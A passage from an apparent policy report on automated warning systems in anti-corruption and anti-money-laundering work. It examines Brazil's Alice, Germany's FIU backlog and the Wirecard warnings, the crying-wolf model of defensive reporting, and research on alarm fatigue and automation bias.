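At seven working days per alert, reviewing all 4,528 alerts from 2021 would occupy about 144 people full time, an eighth of the CGU's current audit staff. At one day per alert, 21 people would be enough. The CGU auditors who described the lack of a standard price method have built a spreadsheet that collects past government prices and removes extreme values. They say it cut some price analyses from as much as two days to about two hours. An auditor still has to decide which past purchases are comparable with the one in the tender.

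The CGU also switches off the worst-performing rules. Borges and colleagues say this has reduced false positives and increased users' trust, but they give no figures for either.

The office is developing ATENA, a system that will use generative AI to draft new audit rules for Alice. Auditors will test and approve the rules before Alice runs them. CGU expects ATENA to cut the time needed to develop a rule from weeks to hours, which would help when the law changes. But each new rule can add false flags, and ATENA does not increase the number of auditors available to review them.

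### Tenders stopped and money saved

Alice's supporters often cite its results in billions of reais. These figures measure different things, and only some of them are savings.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of tenders screened, where Alice could read it | over R$240 billion | 2021 | Gottselig |
| Value of tenders that the CGU chose for preventive audits | R$2.69 billion | 2020 | Dantas and Martins |
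| Value of tenders suspended or cancelled | R$2.70 billion | 2021 | Rocha and colleagues |
| Value of tenders suspended or cancelled | R$9.7 billion | 2019 to June 2022 | Rocha and colleagues |
| Financial benefits | R$1.31 billion | 2021 | Gottselig |
| Financial benefits | R$1.2 billion | 2024 | CGU |

The R$240 billion includes purchases by states, municipalities and other bodies that the CGU does not oversee. The total measures how much spending Alice can screen, and most of the tenders it includes raised no alert.

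The value of a suspended tender can also be much larger than the money saved by suspending it. If a ministry suspends a R$100 million tender, corrects an inflated estimate and buys the same equipment for R$95 million, it saves R$5 million. If it cancels the tender because it never needed the equipment, the saving may be close to the full R$100 million.

A few large tenders can dominate the totals. In 2019 the CGU intervened in 41 tenders worth about R$4.2 billion, an average of roughly R$100 million each. Nine were revoked, 15 suspended and 11 adjusted. That year accounts for R$3.74 billion of the R$9.7 billion in the table. The figures vary between publications. For 2020, Rocha and colleagues report R$500 million in suspended or cancelled tenders, while Dantas and Martins cite R$718 million from the CGU's management report.

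According to the introduction to CGU's 2026 collection, tenders worth more than R$11.7 billion "received alerts" between 2019 and 2023. That amount seems too low, because Alice raises an alert for every tender above R$10 million and screened more than R$240 billion in 2021 alone. It would make more sense as an update of the earlier figure of R$9.7 billion for suspended and cancelled tenders.

Rocha and colleagues cite a report that the TCU counted R$3.8 billion in benefits from Alice in 2019. The CGU's figure for the same year is close, at R$3.74 billion, but it is the value of suspended and cancelled tenders. Adding the two would mix savings with contract values, and might count some tenders twice if both institutions acted on them.

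Of these figures, the recorded benefits are the closest to money saved. They include lower cost estimates, smaller quantities and cancelled purchases, whether the original problem was fraud or bad planning. In 2021 they averaged about R$2 million for each alert with a recorded analysis. The CGU sends the largest and riskiest tenders to its auditors first, so this average can't be used to estimate the savings missed on the 3,882 alerts without a recorded analysis. The benefits also vary widely between alerts, as the data centre tender shows.

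### When users stop using the tool

The CGU has also had the opposite problem, in which auditors hardly used Alice. When they tested it in 2014, some objected that it might draw attention to certain tenders while problems in other tenders went unnoticed. There was also concern that compulsory audits would leave no time to analyse the alerts. In 2015 the CGU made Alice available to all its auditors but let the head of each audit area decide whether to use it, and by 2018 it had fallen out of use.

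CGU staff give different explanations for the interruption in Alice's use. Rocha and colleagues say that the technology was adequate but that the office had no standard procedure mandatory for every area. Borges and colleagues date the interruption to 2016 and cite both technical and organisational limitations. The team that revived Alice added new rules and artificial intelligence, and also redesigned the review procedure and connected the tool to the case system. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which contributed most to the recovery.

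According to Gottselig, many of the CGU's audit units still did not use Alice in 2022. He listed scattered information among the causes and thought that better presentation of the data would encourage the units to use Alice. He did not measure whether false positives had discouraged them from using it.

An office is sometimes right to stop using a tool. Suppose two offices each receive 100 alerts, of which 24 are well founded, about the same share as in Dantas and Martins's sample. The first office is overloaded and reviews 14 at random, so it finds three or four real problems. The second ignores the alerts and spends the same time following up complaints from losing bidders. If the complaints lead to more than four equally serious problems, the second office has used its time better. Neither office can know this unless it records how long its reviews take and what they find.

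Managers can count the open tasks of an overloaded office that uses a case system. An office that deletes the alert emails leaves no such record, so headquarters may believe that somebody is watching its tenders because Alice screens them every day. Developers also get no verdicts from that office to help them identify bad rules. Sending fewer alerts would help the first office but might make no difference to the second, where staff don't open them anyway.

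The European Union has a similar problem with Arachne, the European Commission's risk-scoring tool for EU-funded projects. The authorities that manage the funds send it data on projects, contracts and the organisations that receive the money. Arachne combines this with commercial data on companies and the people behind them, and calculates about 100 risk indicators. Some concern procurement or links between firms, while others show whether a project's costs look unusual compared with those of similar projects. The indicators contribute to a risk score, which officials can use to choose projects for closer checks.

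In a study of 45 EU-funded programmes, authorities reported many false positives from Arachne. These reports are better evidence of the tool's precision than of its false-positive rate, because an official who checks only the flagged projects doesn't know how many clean projects the tool correctly left unflagged. Some false positives are easy to explain. For example, two people may have the same name, or a firm may win contract after contract because it is the only one in a small region that can do a certain kind of work.

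The Commission offers Arachne free of charge, but using it takes staff time. An authority has to prepare and send its data before it gets any scores, and then check the projects that score highly. Staff in a small programme who already know most of its projects may see little reason to do this. An authority with a national screening tool may not want a second set of alerts.

From 2028, EU countries will have to supply data to Arachne's successor, Arachne+. This should fill gaps in the data and could make some links easier to find, such as the same firm receiving money from several programmes. But Alice collected its data automatically, and that did not keep auditors using it. Authorities that now avoid Arachne will also need staff with time to check the scores.

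## When serious warnings go unanswered: overload and other causes

When an agency misses a serious case despite a warning from its software or a bank, overload is a natural explanation: the warning got lost among all the others. But someone may have read the warning and not understood it, or understood it and preferred to do nothing. In those cases, sending fewer warnings might not have helped. Four questions separate the explanations:

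- Did a warning exist?
- Did anyone read it?
- Did the reader understand it?
- Could the reader act on it, and did the reader want to?

Overload mostly causes failures at the second question, as with Alice's unread emails in Brazil. It can also cause failures at the third, because someone with five minutes for a report will usually understand less of it than someone with a day.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from money-laundering control, where failures are best documented. That work overlaps with corruption cases because an official who takes a bribe has to put the money somewhere, and investigators often trace it through suspicious transaction reports.

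### How more reports can carry less information

Banks decide which transactions to report, and they face penalties if they miss laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a formal model of what happens when those penalties become too high. The model follows a single transaction through five steps:

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate, and laundering is the less likely of the two.
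2. The bank can pay to check it. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which also costs money.
4. The authorities see only whether there is a report, and decide how hard to investigate.
5. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 transactions include 100 cases of laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering cases and for 990 legitimate transactions. If the bank reports only the high signals, it sends 1,080 reports, and about 8 per cent of them concern laundering. The 8,920 transactions with a low signal include the other ten laundering cases, or one in 892.

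The bank will report a low-signal transaction too if staying silent costs more than filing:

filing cost < probability of laundering × probability that the authorities uncover it × fine

If a report costs €100 to file and the authorities uncover 1 per cent of unreported laundering, the two sides are equal when the fine is €8.92 million. If the fine is any higher, the bank protects itself by reporting all 10,000 transactions.

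The authorities then can't tell the suspicious transactions from the rest. In the model, they investigate hardest where laundering is most likely. When the bank reports selectively, they investigate about 74 per cent of the reported transactions and 1 per cent of the others, or 892 in all, and uncover 67 laundering cases. When the bank reports everything, they spread the same 892 investigations evenly over 10,000 transactions and uncover about nine cases, as many as they would with no reports at all.

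Fines can also be too low. If checking a transaction costs the bank €1, checking is worthwhile only when the fine is at least about €131,000. The useful fines in this example therefore range from about €131,000 to €8.92 million.

The upper limit on fines moves in ways that policymakers may not expect. If laundering comes to seem more harmful, the authorities investigate more, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be fined, and a previously reasonable fine may become too high. Cheaper reporting has a similar effect. If software cut the cost of filing from €100 to €10, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of €892,000. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a guaranteed period without fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, because they are meant to discourage needless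 reports, not to raise money.

The model assumes that the authorities learn nothing from a report except that it exists. Real reports contain names, amounts and explanations, which staff can use to decide what to read first, so the loss of information should be smaller in practice than in the model. The model also assumes that the authorities punish banks only for missed cases, and that nobody can later verify what a bank knew at the time.

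Takáts's mechanism differs from the overload in Brazil. In his model, the authorities can keep up with the reports they receive, but the reports are less useful because the bank has stopped choosing which transactions to report. An agency could hire enough people to read every report and still have this problem.

### Evidence from the United States and Italy

Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines by FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports defensively, whether or not they found the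 transaction suspicious.

All of this evidence fits the model, but it comes from comparing national trends without a control group. Prosecutors may have had other priorities or charged launderers with different offences. Takáts assumes that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant, which is hard to verify because laundering is secret, and he describes the evidence as scattered.

An Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), had a better design. It used data on inspections by the authorities and on the number and quality of reports that banks filed before and after them. Its difference-in-differences analysis compared the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up with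 an intervention. Contrary to fears raised by the crying-wolf theory, the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

This could still fit Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting, because Italian banks may have been under moderate pressure. But it means that a rise in the number of reports isn't enough to show that banks are crying wolf without a check on the quality of the additional reports.

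### Germany's lost reports

Germany's financial intelligence unit has had several backlogs since 2017, when it moved from the federal criminal police to the customs administration. Reports arrived by fax until mid-November 2017 and staff had to type them into the computer system, so the first backlog had little to do with suspicion or skill. According to the federal government (Bundesregierung), more than 30,000 reports piled up, and the unit did not clear them until July 2018. The number of unprocessed reports later rose from just under 20,000 in January 2019 to about 46,000 that August, according to newspaper figures that members of parliament cited in questions answered by the Bundesregierung (2020).

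In January 2020 the FIU began to filter reports by risk. A person was supposed to analyze in detail each report that matched at least one of its priority risks, while the others stayed in a database. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards for money-laundering control, said the risk-ranking system was based on a keyword search. At the end of 2020 the FIU added FIU Analytics, a machine-learning tool that supports its analysts. The government has refused to explain how the tool works or how many reports it has processed, saying that criminals could use the information.

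Most public information about what followed comes from the Bundesregierung's *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, a written answer to opposition questions from April 2023. In September 2021 Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, assured parliament's finance committee that the FIU no longer had a backlog. The unit's leadership repeated this in February 2022. In October 2022 the ministry told the committee that the FIU had not finished processing 100,963 reports it had classified as relevant since January 2020. In February 2023 the ministry reported another 188,860 whose final status was unclear, bringing the total to 289,823. The opposition gives these figures in the introduction to its questions, citing the ministry's letters, and the government does not dispute them.

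The 100,963 reports had passed the initial screening, so the system had identified them as worth a closer look, but analysts had not finished examining them. For the other 188,860, some staff had not marked the report properly or had not given it a risk profile, so nobody could tell from the database whether anyone had dealt with them.

Overload was part of the cause. The heads of the FIU's operational sections passed reports to analysts only when analysts had time, contrary to the unit's internal instructions. The FIU and its consultants, PwC, blamed a steep rise in the number of reports, inefficient filters and weaknesses in the reporting software. The FIU also cited a rise in urgent cases and the strain of the pandemic. PwC recommended a temporary increase in staff, which implies that the unit was short-staffed.

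However, the government mostly blamed management. The FIU's leadership had left the distribution of work entirely to the section heads and had no system for tracking their progress. The government accepted that the other pressures were real, but said that nobody acted on the backlog because nobody recognised its size. The backlog grew for more than two years while the FIU's leaders told parliament that there wasn't one. An overloaded office that tracks its backlog can at least ask for help or decide openly which reports to drop.

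The filter may have used the wrong criteria. In 2022 the FIU received 337,186 reports and matched 51,538 of them, about 15 per cent, to a priority risk. Yet about 86 per cent of the roughly 24,700 reports it sent to law enforcement in 2020 had no link to any priority risk, according to FATF figures quoted by the opposition. The government replied that analysts had examined every forwarded report by hand, and that the law requires the FIU to pass on evidence of any crime. This means the priorities were a poor guide to which reports analysts would find worth forwarding.

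Poor information in the reports made them harder to sort. The Bundesregierung's *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit* explained in June 2023 that banks have to enter a transaction's amount and country of origin, but that many fill these fields with unusable data. The FIU therefore couldn't provide reliable figures for the amount of money involved in the backlog or the number of reports linked to high-risk countries. In this respect, real reports are closer to the uninformative ones in Takáts's model than their official form suggests.

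To clear the backlog, the FIU set up a task force in December 2022. By March 2023 it had 82 of the unit's own staff and 236 people from other parts of customs, including 64 who normally investigated illegal employment. The newcomers received two and a half to four and a half days of instruction. In January and February the task force completed 12,977 reports.

Time mattered because the FIU normally has to delete a report after three years if it has not passed it to another authority. A report from January 2020 would have reached that limit in January 2023, only a few weeks after the task force started work. The government said that no deadlines had expired when the backlog came to light, but the first were due to expire only a few months later.

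The FIU selected 58,288 of the 289,823 reports, about 20 per cent, for detailed analysis. In its defence, it says it has no reason to believe the backlog weakened the fight against money laundering. It says the backlog did not include reports on terrorist financing or state security, or urgent reports on transactions that a bank has temporarily halted. These reports all go through a separate, faster process.

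Outsiders can't test this defence because the government classified the number of backlog reports that the FIU eventually sent to law enforcement and refused to reveal how the FIU chose the 58,288. The delay probably did little harm if the unit sent very few reports to the police, but if it sent thousands, some investigators received evidence up to three years late. In April 2023 prosecutors in Osnabrück were still investigating whether FIU staff had obstructed justice.

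Figures on another type of warning do show delays. Between January 2020 and November 2022, the FIU received 4,709 pieces of unsolicited information of the kind that foreign financial intelligence units send, and it forwarded 837 of them to law enforcement. It took more than 30 days to forward 721 of those 837, or 86 per cent.

### The bank warnings about Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after executives admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported assets probably did not exist. The case involved accounting fraud rather than bribery, but it is useful here because a parliamentary inquiry questioned the officials who had received warnings about the company.

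The FIU had plenty of warnings about Wirecard. In August 2020 the Bundesregierung (2020) said the unit was reviewing all its information on the company and had a preliminary count of more than 1,000 reports or other items. Press reports summarised in DW's *German agency withheld incriminating Wirecard warnings* (2020) said that 97 of them might be informative and that the FIU had passed on only a small portion. Opposition members wrote in their questions to the Bundesregierung (2021) that, before this review, the unit had considered only two cases worth forwarding.

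A payments company handles money for many customers, and a report can mention it without accusing its managers of anything. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the numbers alone that the FIU ignored about 1,000 warnings of a huge fraud. Two warnings from 2019 are more revealing.

One came from the Italian bank UniCredit, which reported a questionable transaction involving Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard executive. The FIU read the report and passed it to prosecutors in Munich, who quickly replied that they would not pursue the case. Christof Schulte, the head of the FIU, gave this account to the inquiry, according to BloombergQuint's *JPMorgan, UniCredit Gave Germany Wirecard Tips That Went Nowhere*. If he was right, volume at the FIU did not cause this failure, because the FIU understood the report well enough to send it on. It is less clear why the prosecutors declined. They may have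 missed the report's importance, had too little evidence to open a case, or been too busy.

The other warning came from Commerzbank on 26 February 2019. In a transcript published by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2021), a member of the inquiry said that the FIU did not forward it to the Bavarian police until 28 July 2020, together with reports from other institutions and an analysis. By then, 17 months had passed and Wirecard had collapsed.

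The FIU may have read Commerzbank's report despite its growing backlog in 2019. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/51* (2021) records Schulte's testimony that the FIU had analysed one Wirecard report when it arrived. He would not go into detail because prosecutors were still investigating. If he meant the Commerzbank report, someone read it and did not see enough in it to send it to the police.

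The unit's later work also suggests a failure of understanding. When it went back to its database after the allegations became public, it found 173 cases that it had not previously been able to connect with them, according to a member of the inquiry in the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/19* (2021). The connections were much easier to see once analysts knew what to look for. In February 2019, an analyst would have had to suspect a company in Germany's leading stock index on the basis of a few transfers to unfamiliar companies.

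Overload may still have contributed. Connecting reports from several banks takes time, and the FIU's backlog more than doubled during the first eight months of 2019. But a smaller backlog would not have given its analysts an understanding of how the fraud worked or changed the minds of the prosecutors in Munich.

### When officials don't want the warnings

China's Zero Trust programme is the clearest sign that an agency can understand a warning and still not want it. The system compared government databases to look for misconduct by officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that it had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012 in trials covering 30 counties and cities, and that several local governments had stopped using it.

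That works out at about 290 people in each place over six or seven years, or less than one a week. A local discipline office could presumably have coped with that, although the total leaves out any alerts that staff dismissed as unfounded. Unwillingness seems a better explanation than overload. The officials who could switch the system off worked in the same local governments it monitored, and some may have feared for themselves or their colleagues.

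There are less cynical explanations too. People involved in the project said that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so investigators may have found its alerts hard to use. Local governments may also have objected to the amount of personal data it needed. The account comes from a single newspaper, and neither the alerts nor the decisions to drop the system are open to inspection. The case is a plausible example of unwillingness, but it can't show how common that is.

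In Peru, by contrast, a tool called Inspector AI has reportedly doubled the number of cases that officials refer to prosecutors. If the tool caused the increase, it helped with the second and third questions, because staff found or understood more warnings and were willing to pass them on.

This is weak evidence. Referrals can double because an office hires more people, gets a more determined director or lowers its standard for what counts as a case. It also matters whether referrals rose from 10 to 20 or from 500 to 1,000. A convincing test would compare similar offices with and without the tool over the same period and track how many of the additional cases prosecutors took up. Without that last step, the test could not rule out that Inspector AI had only moved the backlog from one office to another.

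### How many reports lead to action

Warnings can join a large queue at the next office, as German figures show. Germany's FIU received 374,693 reports in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2022. It sent 67,024 analysis reports to law enforcement, and only 1,669 cases led to measures under criminal procedure law, or about one for every 40 analysis reports. The figures come from *Verdachtsmeldepflicht auf wesentliche Vorgänge begrenzen* (2026), a position paper by the Genossenschaftsverband Bayern, a Bavarian association that represents cooperative banks.

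The association wants its members to file fewer reports, so it has a reason to present the figures in this way. Investigations often take years, and some of the analysis reports from 2025 may still lead to action. One analysis report can also combine reports from several banks, so the 18 per cent obtained by dividing 67,024 by 374,693 is not the share of reports that the FIU forwards. Even so, the overall picture would change only if a very large number of the 2025 analysis reports later led to action.

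In the United States, FinCEN receives far more reports, about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. There is no official figure for how many led to an investigation. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, asked its members how often law enforcement contacted them about a report. Among the banks that kept track, the median was 4 per cent of reports. This understates how much the authorities use the reports, because an investigator can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

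The same survey helps explain the claim, often made in discussions of overload, that 90 per cent or more of money-laundering alerts are false positives. The claim comes from consultancies, software vendors and banks. In 2017, the banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts from their own monitoring software and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96 per cent of alerts did not produce a report.

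This figure is a rough estimate of the share of alerts that turn out to be unfounded. It differs from the false-positive rate defined earlier, which is the share of legitimate transactions that the software flags. Several alerts may lead to a single report, which makes the software look worse than it is. But a report shows only that a bank was suspicious or was protecting itself against a fine, not that anyone laundered money. The figure also describes alerts inside banks, which discard most of them before financial intelligence units receive the rest, and it doesn't directly apply to alerts about tenders.

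Recent reforms try to reduce defensive reporting or make reports easier to sort. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told banks that they don't need to document every decision not to file a report, and that a transaction just below the $10,000 limit for automatic reporting of cash payments is not in itself a reason to file one. By Takáts's reasoning, making it easier not to file should discourage reports on weak signals. European Union rules that apply from July 2027 provide for a common reporting format, which could reduce unusable entries like those in the German data if banks fill in the new form more carefully than the old one.

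Since November 2022, Germany's FIU has sent reports that pass its automated filter straight to an analyst and handled them in order of arrival. That should prevent another hidden backlog as long as analysts keep up. If they fall behind, urgent cases could end up waiting behind older, trivial ones. The FIU has also agreed with its partner authorities on new criteria for automated filtering, and it evaluated those criteria in May 2024. It has been working with the financial regulator to prepare examples of transactions that banks don't need to report.

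The Bavarian association wants to go further and limit the duty to report to cases with an initial suspicion of a serious crime. This would reduce the number of reports, but a bank that sees a consultant's invoice and a transfer to an official's relative may have no way of knowing that the payment is a bribe, and might no longer report it. The FIU would then not receive the warning or know that it was missing.

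## How people respond to automated warnings

The right person can receive a warning and still mishandle it, as may have happened with Commerzbank's report on Wirecard. An investigator can dismiss a true warning, accept a false one, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that a case is clean.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when it doesn't. An analyst who gets an alert about the Pakistani road and requests the bid documents is complying. If she skips the next tender because it has no alert, she is relying on the tool. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an auditor might delete every email from Alice and still assume Alice would flag any serious problem.

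The participants in most experiments on how people respond to automated warnings were students, drivers, fraud analysts or police officers. Almost all the evidence in this section therefore comes from other groups, and corruption investigators may behave differently.

### False alarms and the habit of ignoring them

Designers of alarm systems usually fear a missed emergency more than a false alarm, so they set the threshold low, which makes false alarms more frequent. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how people who experience frequent false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Takáts used the same fable for banks that report too much, but the problem here is that people stop believing the warnings they receive.

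The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then cancelled the threat. Later warnings frightened them less. In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues ran experiments in which alarms of varying reliability interrupted students who were busy with another task. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

That habit would lead an audit office to miss corrupt tenders. Suppose analysts using the invented tools A and B opened a share of alerts equal to each tool's precision, chosen at random. They would open 14 per cent of tool A's 1,140 alerts and find about 22 corrupt tenders. With tool B, they would open 38 per cent of 316 alerts and find about 46. Tool A flags more of the corrupt tenders, but analysts would miss most of them because its frequent false alarms would lead them to open so few alerts.

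Experiments with drivers give more mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sound cues that sometimes gave false alarms and sometimes missed real hazards. Participants ignored the cues even when they were highly reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems prone to false alarms, but also two in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In another study, false alarms helped because they led drivers to comply with the system less and rely on it less, so drivers were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

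In Dantas and Martins's small sample, 76 per cent of alerts were unfounded, but a figure like this can't be used to calculate how many alerts auditors will ignore. The CGU reports that users trusted Alice more after the office switched off the worst rules, which the cry-wolf effect would explain.

### When it is rational to do nothing

A reviewer who dismisses most alerts may be tired or careless, or she may be making the best decisions she can. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, helps to distinguish between these possibilities.

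In the theory, each case gives the reviewer an overall impression of how suspicious it looks. Corrupt cases look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, because some honest tenders look odd and some rigged ones look normal. Two quantities then describe the reviewer:

- Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists also call it sensitivity, but it is different from the share of corrupt cases that software flags.
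- The criterion is the level of suspicion at which she acts.

A reviewer with a low d′ can't tell the groups apart well and needs better information or more skill. A reviewer with a high criterion may see the difference clearly but want stronger evidence before acting.

The best criterion depends on the costs of the two errors. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the rule for cybersecurity alerts. If correct decisions cost nothing, a reviewer should act when:

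probability that the case is real ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, an investigator should act on any warning with a probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A score of 0.2 is therefore enough to open a case, even though it may look low, provided the score is an accurate probability. Chowdhury and Tanvir found that a display built on this rule greatly reduced losses, but their analysts were simulations that applied fixed cut-offs, so the study doesn't show whether real people would follow it.

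Bayes' rule turns the same condition into a formula that contains the base rate. The reviewer should act when:

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common this much evidence is among corrupt cases than among clean ones. The base rate is the share of corrupt cases among those the reviewer sees. If she sees only alerts, the base rate is the tool's precision.

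The table shows the formula's results for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who judges a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm. The calculation assumes that her impressions of the groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and that she bases them on evidence the tool has not already used.

| Cases she reviews | Share that are corrupt | Corrupt cases she dismisses | Clean cases she refers |
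|---|---|---|---|
| A balanced test set | 50% | 1% | 78% |
| Tool B's alerts | 38% | 3% | 68% |
| Tool A's alerts | 14% | 14% | 34% |
| Tool A's alerts where corruption is four times rarer | 4% | 44% | 9% |
| All tenders, with no tool | 2% | 62% | 4% |

Her skill is the same in every row. At a base rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 tenders include 20 corrupt ones. She misses about 12 of these and refers about 35 honest ones. If she kept the criterion that suited the balanced set, she would miss practically none but refer 768 honest tenders, more than any investigations department could handle.

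Overload also changes the best criterion, because a false referral does more harm in a busy office, where it takes time away from another case. If a miss were only three times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer of tool A's alerts would dismiss 39 per cent of the corrupt cases instead of 14 per cent. An office can therefore become more reluctant to act without anyone getting tired or losing skill.

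Reviewers may also weigh errors differently from their employer, because a firm that an agency wrongly accuses will complain, while a missed bribe may never come to light. If a reviewer expects as much trouble from a false accusation as from a missed bribe, her best criterion for judging tool A's alerts leads her to dismiss 68 per cent of the corrupt ones. Better training in recognising cover bids would help her, but she would still have a reason to be cautious.

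### Missing what seldom appears

Psychologists have found the same reluctance in people who search images for rare objects. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

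Later work has mostly confirmed this result. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average difference in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

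The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the publications lacked the data needed.

Professional experience doesn't appear to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that many attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

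People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a similar gap among auditors would be worrying, because an auditor who sees split contracts every month may see a scheme built around compulsory site visits only once in a career.

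Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In one influential model, rarity can shift both how much evidence people need before calling something a target and how long they search before giving up. In another experiment, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had responded too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame drifting attention. They studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of the images.

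Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for auditors, who seldom learn whether a tender they dismissed was clean.

Without feedback, people can also drift the other way. In experiments, volunteers sorting items into categories widened a category as its members became rarer. An auditor who sees fewer and fewer clear cases of favouritism might likewise start to treat weaker ones as suspicious. This widening has not reliably appeared in search tasks, so it is hard to predict which pattern an anti-corruption office would show.

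### Trusting the tool too much

Ignoring alarms is the opposite of automation bias. Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the tool raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow the tool even though it is wrong.

In a simulated flight task run by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), some participants had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and others had to watch the instruments themselves. Participants with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than the others did. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were always correct.

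An analyst using the Pakistani screening tool could make either an omission error or a commission error. She makes an omission error if she treats two PKR 40 million contracts as clean because they raised no alert, forgetting that they were too small for the tool to screen. She makes a commission error if she opens an inquiry over a misattributed price without checking the scan.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that both experts and novices monitor an automated system less carefully when it is highly reliable. When researchers made a system less reliable, people noticed more of its failures, but still fewer than people who worked without it. Reducing false alarms should make staff more likely to act on warnings, but they may then look less closely for what the tool missed.

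People don't always follow an automated score when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline who saw a risk score for each call. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers knew things about the calls that the score did not reflect, and corruption investigators often have similar knowledge of their cases.

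This is better evidence about public servants than a flight simulation provides, because the workers were making real decisions. But the same paper cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance, and both are common in an overloaded audit office. It also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions.

### Following advice that fits

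Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias in decisions about public services in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment produced no evidence of automation bias.

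This doesn't contradict the flight simulation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person, while Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none. People can follow advice too readily whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

A second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was about the same for advice from the algorithm and from the expert. Because of this selective adherence, a person who reviews an algorithm's output may let through errors that match her prejudices.

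In a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. Only one of the two experiments that tested for selective adherence to stereotypes therefore found it, and its participants were not working officials.

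*‘Just like I thought’* provides evidence from working officials, though about professional judgment rather than ethnic stereotypes. Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system, and they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own intuition. This can protect against bad advice, because an experienced officer may be right to reject it, but it also means that a tool may have little influence in the cases where it could help most.

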